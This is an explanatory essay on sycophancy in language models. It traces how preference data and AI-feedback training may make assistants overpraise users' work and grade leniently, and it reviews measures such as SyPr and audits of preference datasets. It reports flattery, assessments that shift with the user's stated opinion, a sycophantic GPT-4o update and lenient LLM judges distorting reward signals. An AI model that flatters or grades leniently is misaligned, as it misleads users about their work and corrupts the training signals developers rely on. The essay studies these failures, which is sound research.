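# Flattery in feedback training data and lenient grading by language models

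## The same model as assistant, grader and source of reward

Large language models power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and researchers also use them as graders to score essays, review papers, compare answers and check code, and often use the verdicts to train other models. As assistants, these models are prone to sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy, for example by flattering their work.

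In an invented example, a user shows an assistant a plan for a business that will deliver fresh herbs to restaurants in a small town. The plan assumes that half the restaurants will sign up within three months, and it leaves out the cost of the van. The user mentions having worked on it for weeks and asks what the assistant thinks. The assistant calls the plan exciting and well thought out, and adds a tip about social media. An hour later, a program sends the same plan to the same model and asks for a score out of ten, which will be used to train a second model to write business plans. The model gives the plan a 7, though a careful human reader would give it a 3.

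Both responses are too kind, but the training that shaped the first may not have caused the second. The model may have given the plan a 7 simply because it failed to notice the missing van, a mistake that a model that had never dealt with a user could also make. Separating the two explanations requires having the model score the same plan, with no author named, before and after any training that rewarded warm replies. If the score is higher after training, the training has affected the grading.

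### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). A base model makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question about the capital of France, for example, with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert (2026) gives this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, which developers call post-training.

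Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to reproduce the replies token by token. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and whatever manner the example replies have.

Next comes preference tuning, which teaches the model which of two replies is better. People read pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. In the classic method these choices train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B to the gap between their scores r:

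P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A one-point gap between two scores gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a two-point gap gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its gaps fit the choices people made. Only the gap counts, so scores of 4 and 3 give the same chance as scores of 9 and 8. The formula also leaves out the reason for each choice, so if people pick the kinder of two comments on an essay because it is kinder, the reward model learns to give points for kindness. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, but they learn from the same choices.

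In reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more likely. Many of these algorithms compare each reply with the average for its group, so a reply is reinforced for scoring above that average, whatever its absolute score. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting far from a frozen copy of an earlier version, because the reward only approximates quality and a model optimized too hard for it ends up exploiting its flaws. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022 with about 10,000 example replies, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Later recipes use many more rounds and far more data.

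Developers often don't need a reward model for mathematics and code, because a program can check the answer or run the tests. But no program can check whether a business plan is good, so a person or a model has to judge it.

### Scores, choices and checklists

A language model in that role is called an LLM judge. In their survey of the practice, *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the general case as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J reads one or more candidates C and returns a result R, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. Most of what follows involves three forms of judging.

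The judge can score one item alone, as in the herb-delivery case. This takes only one call per item, but the scores have no fixed reference point, and an overgenerous judge sets them too high. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which set out the method for chat assistants, warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

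The model can also choose between two items. The number of comparisons grows quickly if every item is compared with every other, since ten plans make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. But leniency doesn't affect the choice if it is equal for both items. The model picks the worse plan only when it overrates that plan by more than it overrates the better one.

The judge can also work through a checklist, called a rubric. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional knowledge work, uses a strict version of this method. Each task has 15 criteria, and the judge marks each one pass or fail without seeing the others, so it can't let a good marketing section make up for a missing cost estimate. But how lenient a judge can be still depends heavily on how the items are worded. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One item requires exactly five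 distinct artifacts, which leaves little room for leniency. Another requires informative and engaging language that stimulates curiosity, and a lenient judge could pass almost any response on that item.

Generosity of this kind is leniency when the grader systematically errs in the favourable direction, for example by accepting bad work more often than it rejects good work. Applying a deliberately low standard is not leniency. KWBench's designers instructed its judge to pass a criterion if the response covers its substance, even imperfectly, so a high pass rate under that standard is not evidence of leniency.

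Developers can add a reference answer to any of these forms. When Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, accepted wrong answers in 3 of 20 trials, compared with 14 of 20 without a reference answer.

### Why developers reuse the assistant as judge

AI feedback means scores or preferences from a language model that developers use for training in place of human ratings. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two ways to use it. The language model can label pairs of replies, which are then used to train a reward model, or it can provide the reward directly during reinforcement learning. Anthropic made the idea well known in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model picks the better of two replies based on a written list of principles.

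Price explains much of the spread of AI preference labels. Lambert puts a single human label at a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, against less than a cent for one from a strong model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Collecting more labels averages out the noise, but it does not remove a shared bias towards generosity.

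Some developers have trained separate models just for judging, but Lambert thinks this is seldom worth the trouble because the leading general models already get extensive training as judges. Zheng and colleagues had earlier expected chat models to judge well because developers had trained them on human preferences, so that they "already exhibit strong human alignment". GPT-4 did agree with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But preference training is also suspected of teaching models to flatter. If people's preferences include a liking for praise, a judge trained on those preferences may have learned to favor praise too.

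More recent systems combine the two roles more closely. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own judgments, pooled by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models. On tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained also judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek's reasons are that this method lets the scoring draw on the model's reasoning ability and needs only a small set of human annotations. *AudioRSI* (2026), a system for reasoning about sound, likewise uses a copy of the model as its critic, but keeps a separate reward for correct final answers.

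In systems like these, a single network can praise the plan in the herb-delivery case, score it and learn from the score.

### The argument in four premises

The worry that links flattery to bad training can be broken into four claims:

1. Some of the data that developers use to train assistants rewards more praise than the users' work deserves.
2. Assistants learn from this data to overpraise.
3. What they learn also raises the grades they give when there is no user to please.
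4. Those lenient grades distort the models that train on them.

Put this way it sounds like one smooth slide, but each claim can be true while the next is false.

Training on feedback that favours praise can make an assistant overpraise, but other parts of its training can apparently prevent this if their influence is strong enough. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the result was noticeably more sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists flattery among the symptoms and dates the start of the rollback to April 28. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, was that the changes had weakened the influence of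 its primary reward signal, which suggests that this signal had been limiting sycophancy.

A model trained to praise users won't necessarily grade leniently, because models learn what to write in a given context, and talking to a person with weeks of work at stake is quite different from scoring a block of text. A model could learn to be warm in the first context and remain severe in the second, much as a teacher may encourage a pupil in conversation and still fail the exam paper. Models can also be trained specifically to judge, as DeepSeek-V4 was, and that could undo any effect of the assistant training on their standards. But preference tuning does tend to affect behaviour beyond the contexts it was applied to. It rewards whole replies rather than particular words, and Lambert reports that it generalises across domains far better than supervised fine-tuning. Training a model to respond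 favourably to users' plans might well make it judge plans favourably in general. It takes an experiment to find out which effect is larger.

Finding a lenient judge would not show that flattery in its training data caused the leniency, because models can also overrate work when they miss errors, when the rubric is vague, or when an answer is long and confident. Any of these faults may still be a serious problem for whoever relies on the judge.

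Lenient grades need not do harm. Suppose three business plans deserve 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 6, 7 and 8. Each plan's score is still the same distance from the group average, so an algorithm that learns from that comparison gets the same signal as before. The harm comes from uneven leniency. If the judge gives all three plans an 8, there is no signal to learn from, and if it gives the worst plan the highest mark, the model being trained learns to write worse plans. The choice of judge can have a large effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping the judge while keeping the rubric fixed changed the trained model about as much as the training itself did. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the share of criteria that a judge from the reward model's family passed and a second judge failed rose from 27.5% to about 45% after training. Neither result shows that praise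 caused the problem.

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had one open-weight model, Qwen 3.6-27B, write its own training tasks and rubrics, check them, judge its answers and learn from the verdicts. For reinforcement learning, the reward was the share of rubric items passed multiplied by the share of sections passed in a document describing how the model should behave. An answer that passes four of five items and six of eight sections earns 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. After training, sycophancy had fallen slightly. On questions where a user disputes the model's answer, the model ended on the correct one 85.9% of the time, up from 84.2%. A version trained instead by supervised fine-tuning on answers the model had selected itself reached 86.3%. These results count against any claim that self-grading must increase sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about praise, because the test measures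 whether a model gives way under pushback. A model that holds its ground there could still praise work too generously, for example by giving the herb-delivery plan a 7.

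## When praise for a user's work is excessive

Praise is a positive evaluation of a person's traits, actions or products. It becomes sycophantic when it exceeds what the quality of the work and the user's expected ability warrant. For example, calling a plan for a herb-delivery business "well thought out" is excessive if the plan leaves out the cost of the van.

Psychologists sometimes judge whether praise is excessive by its wording. *Parental praise and children's exploration*, an experiment with parents and their children, counts praise as inflated if it contains a word such as "incredibly" or "amazing". This makes inflated praise easy to count, but the method can include strong praise that is deserved and miss excessive praise that is plainly worded. For example, "This plan is ready for investors" uses no strong words, but it could cost the user a good deal of money if the plan isn't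 ready.

### Agreement, validation, politeness and encouragement

Praise differs from agreement, which means taking the user's side on a question. An assistant can agree that restaurants want fresher herbs without rating the user's plan, and it can reject the plan's sign-up forecast and still call the plan brilliant. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) also separates praise from emotional validation and encouragement. "I understand why you feel that way" acknowledges a feeling and "keep trying" urges the user on, but neither is a judgment of quality. Politeness is also distinct from praise, since softening "this forecast is wrong" to "this forecast looks high to me" makes the criticism easier to hear without withdrawing it.

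A single reply often mixes all of these, but the distinctions matter for measurement. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested an existing score for emotional validation, and it did no better than chance at identifying replies that human annotators had marked as overpraising. Earlier work also suggests that models represent praise and agreement separately.

Deserved encouragement is harder to distinguish from flattery because it often contains praise. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes Writor, a tool that comments on people's writing. To keep it from flattering users, its designers had it praise particular achievements, such as a last sentence that sums up the paragraph, instead of giving a general "great job". They also had it offer slightly more suggestions than compliments. A reader can check specific praise, but it can still be false. For example, an assistant could praise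 the herb plan for treating vehicle costs carefully when it doesn't.

Encouragement can be hard to distinguish from excessive praise in exam feedback. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a model commenting on statistics exams wrote "Good work" to students whose answers were not correct. The researchers say this may be encouragement, but they worry that it distracts students from the corrections. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in higher education, where models included praise in 47–57% of their feedback to students who scored 0 to 2, compared with 22.6% for human instructors. The instructors' tone also grew warmer as grades rose, while the models' tone barely changed.

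These counts make overpraise likely but don't prove it, because a student who scored 2 usually got something right, and the praise may have been for that. I find the flat tone more worrying, because a student who gets much the same warmth at every grade can't use it to judge how the exam went.

### The child and the engineer

Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it as well as on the quality of the work. Suppose a five-year-old and an engineer both work out the same simple sum correctly, and an assistant tells each of them "Great job working through the problem!" Most people would find the reply kind to the child and faintly insulting to the engineer.

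Vennemeyer and colleagues explain this by the user's expected ability. Among real replies from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to simple arithmetic, they class an enthusiastic "Great job" to a five-year-old as warranted and a "Great work!" to an engineer as excessive. The explanation works because "great job" combines a claim about the answer, which is right in both cases, with a claim about the achievement, which is considerable for a five-year-old and trivial for an engineer. A grader marking the sum needs to judge only the answer, so it should give both users the same mark.

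Guessing a person's ability is risky, though. In *You did incredibly well!*, Schoneveld and Brummelman (2023) asked 106 primary school teachers what they would say to hypothetical pupils who had earned one of the highest grades in the class. Of the praise for pupils from poor families, 23% was inflated, compared with 14% for pupils from rich families. Praise that allows for low ability can also make others think a pupil is less able. The researchers told 63 children aged 10 to 13 about two pupils with equal scores. When one pupil had heard "You did INCREDIBLY well!" and the other "You did well!", 79% of the children thought the first pupil was less smart.

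Language models show a related bias. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four older models comment on 600 school essays, changing only a line that described the student. Students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism for identical essays. A rule that allows more praise wherever expectations are lower could excuse this. But the models didn't follow such a rule consistently, because students labelled as low achievers got less praise than those labelled as high achievers. An estimate of a user's ability is more reliable when it is based on something the user has shown, such as earlier attempts at similar problems, than on a group label.

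### The 2023 test: does the comment change with the user?

In the first widely used test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured whether an assistant's comments changed when the user revealed a stake in the work. They did not try to establish how much praise the work deserved. Their paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems.

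For each text, the assistant first wrote a baseline comment with no hint of the user's opinion. The researchers then added a sentence to the request, such as "I wrote the poem", "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem", and collected a new comment. GPT-4 compared the two comments and picked the more positive one. Feedback positivity is the share of texts for which GPT-4 picked the new comment. A value near 50% means that the added sentence made no systematic difference. The overall sycophancy score is feedback positivity when the user favours the text minus feedback positivity when the user doesn't. In an invented example, if GPT-4 picked the new comment 85% of the time after "I really like" and 20% after "I really dislike", the score would be 65 points.

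The assistants generally wrote more positive comments when users said they liked or had written the text, and more negative ones when users said they disliked it. For example, Claude 2 commented on an argument about why the sun looks white from space. It called the argument scientifically strong and accepted its premise that sunlight mixes all the visible colours when told that the user liked it, but called the same premise flawed when told that the user disliked it. These comments contradict each other, so the user's opinion changed Claude 2's assessment of the argument as well as its tone.

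But the score measures tone relative to a baseline, and the baseline may be too positive or too harsh. An assistant that calls every business plan brilliant, whoever wrote it, would score near 50% and look free of sycophancy. An assistant that is unfairly harsh by default and becomes fair when the user claims authorship would look sycophantic. The score also ignores how much warmer the feedback is, so a slightly warmer comment counts as much as a gushing one.

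Sharma and colleagues had a model write the 300 arguments, each with a named logical error and a target rating for soundness from 1 to 9. Those ratings give some indication of quality, but the positivity score doesn't use them, so it can't establish how far a comment overrates the work. The score suited their purpose, which was to show that feedback depends on the user, and researchers still use it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies it to critiques of mathematics, arguments and poems.

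### SyPr: observed praise minus warranted praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues built their measure, SyPr, to fill that gap. It needs the user's contribution, the model's reply, and a persona that indicates who the user is.

The first step is to add up the praise in the reply. A language model labels any praise in each sentence as praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought this through carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). It also rates the intensity of the praise, which the researchers convert to a number between 0 and 1. "That's correct" counts as praise, but at the bottom of the scale. The sum for each type is the observed praise, P, which can exceed 1 if several sentences contain praise.

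The next step estimates how much praise the situation warrants. V is the quality of the contribution, from 0 to 1, and E is the score that someone like this user would be expected to get on such tasks. The formula is:

W = α · σ(β₀ + βΔ · (V − E))

Here σ is the logistic function, the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and its value lies between 0 and 1. The difference V − E is positive when the user does better than expected. βΔ sets how sharply warranted praise rises with that difference, β₀ sets the level of praise for a user who performs exactly as expected, and α is the maximum. The curve flattens near the top, so warranted praise stays limited however well the user does.

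The excess is whatever remains after subtraction:

excess = max(0, P − W)

The final score is a weighted sum of the excess for person, process and outcome. Too little praise counts as zero excess.

The sum solved by the child and the engineer shows how this works. Take α = 1, β₀ = 0 and βΔ = 4, which are illustrative values chosen for easy arithmetic, and let the observed praise be 0.8, all of one type. A correct answer has V = 1. Expected ability is 0.25 for the child and 0.95 for the engineer. For the child, V − E is 0.75, so W = σ(3), or about 0.95, which is more than the praise given. For the engineer, V − E is only 0.05, so W = σ(0.2), or about 0.55, and 0.25 of the praise is excess. The same reply to a wrong answer would be excessive for both:

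| User and answer | V | E | Warranted praise | Excess when observed praise is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, correct | 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Engineer, correct | 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Child, wrong | 0 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Engineer, wrong | 0 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

Whether praise for the engineer is excessive depends heavily on the parameters. Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted theirs to human judgments and got α ≈ 3.22, β₀ ≈ −1.34 and βΔ ≈ 4.23. With those values, the engineer's correct answer warrants about 0.79 and the child's about 2.77, so praise of 0.8 for the engineer is barely excessive. W is better understood as a ceiling on praise, since it makes little sense to say that the child ought to get 2.77.

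The fitted ceiling also applies separately to each type of praise. A reply to the engineer could contain 0.7 of praise for the person, 0.7 for the process and 0.7 for the outcome, 2.1 in all, without any of it counting as excessive.

### How often models overpraise

The researchers ran the measure on 13,200 combinations of persona, contribution and prompt. Some contributions were answers to grade-school mathematics problems or multiple-choice questions in chemistry and economics. Others were moral arguments or statements that only sound profound, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In half the cases the user added "What do you think?"

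| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excessive praise | Excessive, no question added | Excessive, "What do you think?" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

Most replies with praise therefore stayed within the limit. Asking for an opinion raised the rate of excessive praise in all four models, which matters because people who want feedback usually do ask. (The two figures for GPT-5.4 average about 11%, and with equal numbers of each prompt they should average 15.1%, so at least one of the three is probably wrong.)

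The overall rates combine subjects with very different results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7%. There is little to praise in a multiple-choice answer beyond its being correct, whereas a moral argument can always be called nuanced. Business plans and essays are more like moral arguments in this respect, so the low rates for chemistry are little evidence that models won't overpraise them.

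Every model praised users' work far more often than it praised the users themselves, for example by calling an ordinary argument brilliant. Praise for insight (depth, originality or nuance) was the most common kind and the most often excessive. Praise for getting a task done was excessive in only about 4–5% of replies. This pattern is relevant to grading, where models also rate the work.

The models also adjusted their praise far too little to match what was warranted. When the researchers sorted GPT-5.4's replies into ten groups by warranted praise, average warranted praise, summed over the three types, rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest. Average observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Praise was excessive in the lowest group, where users had earned almost none but still got some.

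### How well the measure matches human judgment

Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as containing warranted or excessive praise. They fitted SyPr to some of these labels and tested it on the rest. Its AUROC was 0.919, meaning it had a 91.9% chance of scoring a random reply with excessive praise above a random reply without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect classifier would give 1. GPT-5.4 reached only 0.700 when given the whole conversation and a rubric for sycophantic praise, which suggests that a capable general model can be mediocre at judging flattery even when told to look for it.

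The comparison somewhat favours SyPr, because the researchers tuned it to their own labels but did not tune the judge. Just adding up the praise, without adjusting for quality or ability, already gave 0.851.

A stricter check used two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years of classroom experience, who received a definition of praise but no training in the method. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between annotators, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.742 between the two researchers, 0.581 between the two teachers, and 0.454 on average between teachers and researchers. SyPr's AUROC fell to 0.843 against the teachers' labels, still well above the judge's 0.699. So people outside the team recognise excessive praise, but their thresholds for it differ, and a figure such as 15.1% depends on whose threshold the measure uses.

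For the same reason, small differences between models don't mean much. SyPr puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 below GPT-5.4, but the researchers' own labels put it slightly above, at 18.6% to 17.0%, with overlapping margins of error.

A more basic limit is that SyPr covers only the praise in a reply. An assistant that describes the herb plan neutrally and doesn't mention the missing van scores zero because it gave no praise, but its user is no better informed than one who was flattered.

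### Do experts count it as sycophancy?

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise of the user averaged 1.74, the fourth-highest rating. Abandoning a correct position under pushback had the highest, at 2.13. Subtler treatment of the user as a person, through deference, a comforting tone or the omission of hurtful feedback, averaged a near-neutral 0.14.

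The experts disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Reliability was 0.96 for the combined ratings of all 106 experts but only 0.184 for a single expert, so one researcher's opinion is a poor guide to another's. The item also referred to praise directed at the user, but SyPr most often flags praise directed at the user's work.

Because researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy, two benchmarks cited by Ye and colleagues rank Google's Gemini in opposite ways. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a test of giving way to factual rebuttals, and as the least sycophantic on a test of validation and indirectness in personal advice. Of the 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement on checkable claims and only 12 with open praise.

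### Warm wording with an unchanged verdict

Tests that rely on tone can also penalise tact. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied conversational receptiveness, a way of showing willingness to engage with someone's view while disagreeing with it. A receptive critic might tell a user that it is easy to see why they like a poem, but that the poem has serious flaws.

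The researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose cases in which the top human comment said yes, and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite those comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict. A second model classified 97.9% of the rewrites as giving the same verdict. The rewrites still scored markedly higher on a combination of four existing indicators of sycophancy. Most of the increase came from emotional validation and from the positivity comparison that Sharma and colleagues introduced. Nearly every rewrite counted as validating or as more positive than the original.

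In an experiment with 200 people, softer, more receptive versions of the human comments scored 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. Even participants who thought the poster was in the wrong preferred them. The gain was only 0.13 points for model-written comments, which were already more receptive. These results suggest that warmth in a comment isn't always a fault, but they are stated preferences about moral advice. They don't show that anyone would act on the criticism, or that feedback on essays and plans works the same way.

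Warmth can still affect the verdict. Isley and colleagues tested this by giving models the same conflict twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral third-person account, and comparing how much blame each reply assigned. A score of 0.5 means no overall bias, and a higher score means the model was more lenient toward the user. Instructing Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead settled on a judgment first and then revised only the wording, both became much more receptive and their scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50.

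## How praise for users enters training data

Suppose a developer collects example replies for supervised fine-tuning. One prompt contains the plan for the herb-delivery business, and the example reply begins "What a great idea, you've clearly done your research!" before suggesting a spring launch. Nothing in the example shows whether its writer checked the plan before complimenting it. If most example replies to shared work open with a compliment, the model can learn to open its own replies that way by default.

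A preference pair might contain the same plan with two replies. Reply A is the warm one. Reply B points out that the plan leaves out the cost of the van and gives no reason to expect so many sign-ups. A rater who picks A may have liked the compliment or the tip about spring, or may also have failed to notice the missing van cost, but the pair records only which reply the rater chose.

Accurate praise can have the same effect as the undeserved praise in these examples if the data contains little weak work. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, each with a warm reply and a critical reply to someone's plan. Raters choose the warm reply for 70% of the 900 good plans and the critical reply for 70% of the 100 weak ones. These are sensible choices, and the warm reply wins 660 of the 1,000 comparisons. If the reward model can detect warmth but can't distinguish good plans from weak ones, it fits this data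 best under the Bradley-Terry formula by adding ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66 points, for warmth on every plan, including the weak ones. With 500 good plans and 500 weak ones, the same raters would produce no bonus for warmth.

A reward model that could recognise weak plans would do better, adding about 0.85 points for warmth on good plans and subtracting 0.85 on weak ones. What the model learns about warmth therefore depends on how rare weak plans are and how hard they are to spot. Warmth usually shows in the first line of a reply, but noticing that a plan lacks a van takes some thought about how herbs get to restaurants.

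### What people reward when they choose between replies

Sharma and colleagues looked for such a bonus in real choices as early as 2023. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or more empathetic, and gave each feature φ a value of +1, 0 or −1. A regression then estimated a weight α for each feature:

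P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference between the two scores split into named parts. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies also had an advantage. The result made human preferences a plausible source of flattery, but the matching feature did not record whether the user was right, and it concerned users' views more than the quality of their work.

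In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked the missing question of whether the user deserved the agreement. They audited HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between replies, usually from two different models. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four replies.

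The researchers kept conversations in which the user made at least one claim, which left about 42,000. The language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave each claim a label such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It also rated each reply's agreeableness on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

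One category of claims, those about the user's actions and outputs, is closely related to praise. Sycophancy in this category means praising the user's plans, decisions, or creative and intellectual work without enough criticism. In the researchers' example, a user wants to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency and objects when the assistant raises concerns. In the sycophantic reply, the assistant drops the concerns, tells the user they have clearly thought it through, and suggests lenders. Claims in this category appear in about half of the HH-RLHF conversations and about two thirds of those in the other datasets.

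| Gap in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable reply, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| More agreeable reply, valid claims about the user's actions and outputs | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| More agreeable reply, unverifiable claims about the user's actions and outputs | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Reply that wrongly agrees | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
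| Reply that wrongly objects | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

People tended to prefer the more agreeable reply, but only slightly. The two replies were equally agreeable in 40% of HH-RLHF comparisons, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. Excluding these ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. A 59% win rate corresponds to an advantage of roughly 0.36 points on the Bradley-Terry scale.

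Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the usual story, in which people like flattery and models learn it from them. The preference for agreeable replies was often largest where agreement was appropriate, and replies that wrongly agreed had an advantage of at most 2.3 points. If the usual story were right, the preference should be broad and clearest where the user is wrong. The datasets also differed when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, with a gap of +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference therefore seems to depend on who is choosing and what they have been asked to do.

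The results for praise of work are less reassuring. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people also preferred the more agreeable reply when nobody could verify the user's claim about their work, as is the case for many claims about a new business plan. The preference grew when users seemed to want approval. For valid claims of all types in Chatbot Arena, the gap was 13.4 points when the user invited criticism and 21.8 when the user was defensive or plainly looking for validation. A user who mentions spending weeks on a plan may well come across that way.

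The disadvantage of wrongly objecting to a valid claim, shown in the last row of the table, may matter more than the advantage of wrongly agreeing, shown in the row above. In Chatbot Arena, the disadvantage was 4.1 points, twice the size of the advantage. A rater who knows their plan is sound has good reason to reject unfair criticism, but a model that can't judge plans well could learn from this that praise is safer than criticism.

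Another difficulty is that a language model assigned the validity labels. If that model judges users' work leniently, it will mark some weak plans as valid, and the audit will count praise for them as appropriate. The researchers had two other models grade many of the same pairs, and the overall gaps stayed positive. But the three graders agreed on which reply was more agreeable in only 54–61% of pairs, and their agreement on the overall direction doesn't rule out that all three are lenient.

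The agreeableness scale doesn't measure the strength of praise either. "Yes, that works" and "this is brilliant" can both count as explicit validation. The case closest to overpraise is an invalid claim about the user's own work. Among American annotators in Community Alignment, the more agreeable reply won 53 of these comparisons, lost 40 and tied in 93, which is too few to support a conclusion.

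An audit of labels also can't show what a model would learn from them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these datasets, although in a separate experiment they trained one against rubrics for traits such as supportiveness. They point out that data full of valid claims may rightly reward validation and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly. The 900 good plans raise the same problem, and only training can show whether a model learns that association. Reinforcement learning can in theory amplify a small bonus for agreement, and other rewards can cancel it.

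### Is it already there after fine-tuning?

Some open models come with a saved copy, or checkpoint, from each stage of training, so researchers can test when sycophancy appears. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) does this for SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The first of its three tests checks whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user disputes it. The second checks whether the model adopts the user's stated opinions on politics, philosophy and language research. The third covers personal advice, where a model may validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

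Across nine combinations of model and test, the fine-tuned model had at least 92% of the score of the preference-tuned model that followed it. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The results for OLMo 3, which rose on every test, are among the least favourable to preference tuning:

| OLMo 3 7B, sycophancy score (%) | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
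|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Adopts the user's opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

The biggest increase on the opinion test came from the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which doesn't involve people's preferences.

The 92% figure measures how much sycophancy is present after fine-tuning, including whatever the base model already had. On the first test, fine-tuning made OLMo 3 less sycophantic. The figure comes from the opinion test, where Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference tuning; 84.8 is 92% of 92.0. This calculation treats zero as the natural starting point, but a model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50%. Measured from 50%, 83% of the preference-tuned model's excess was already present after fine-tuning,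 and more than half was present in the base model, which scored 72.1%. Most of the excess still came before preference tuning, so the correction doesn't overturn Yang and colleagues' conclusion.

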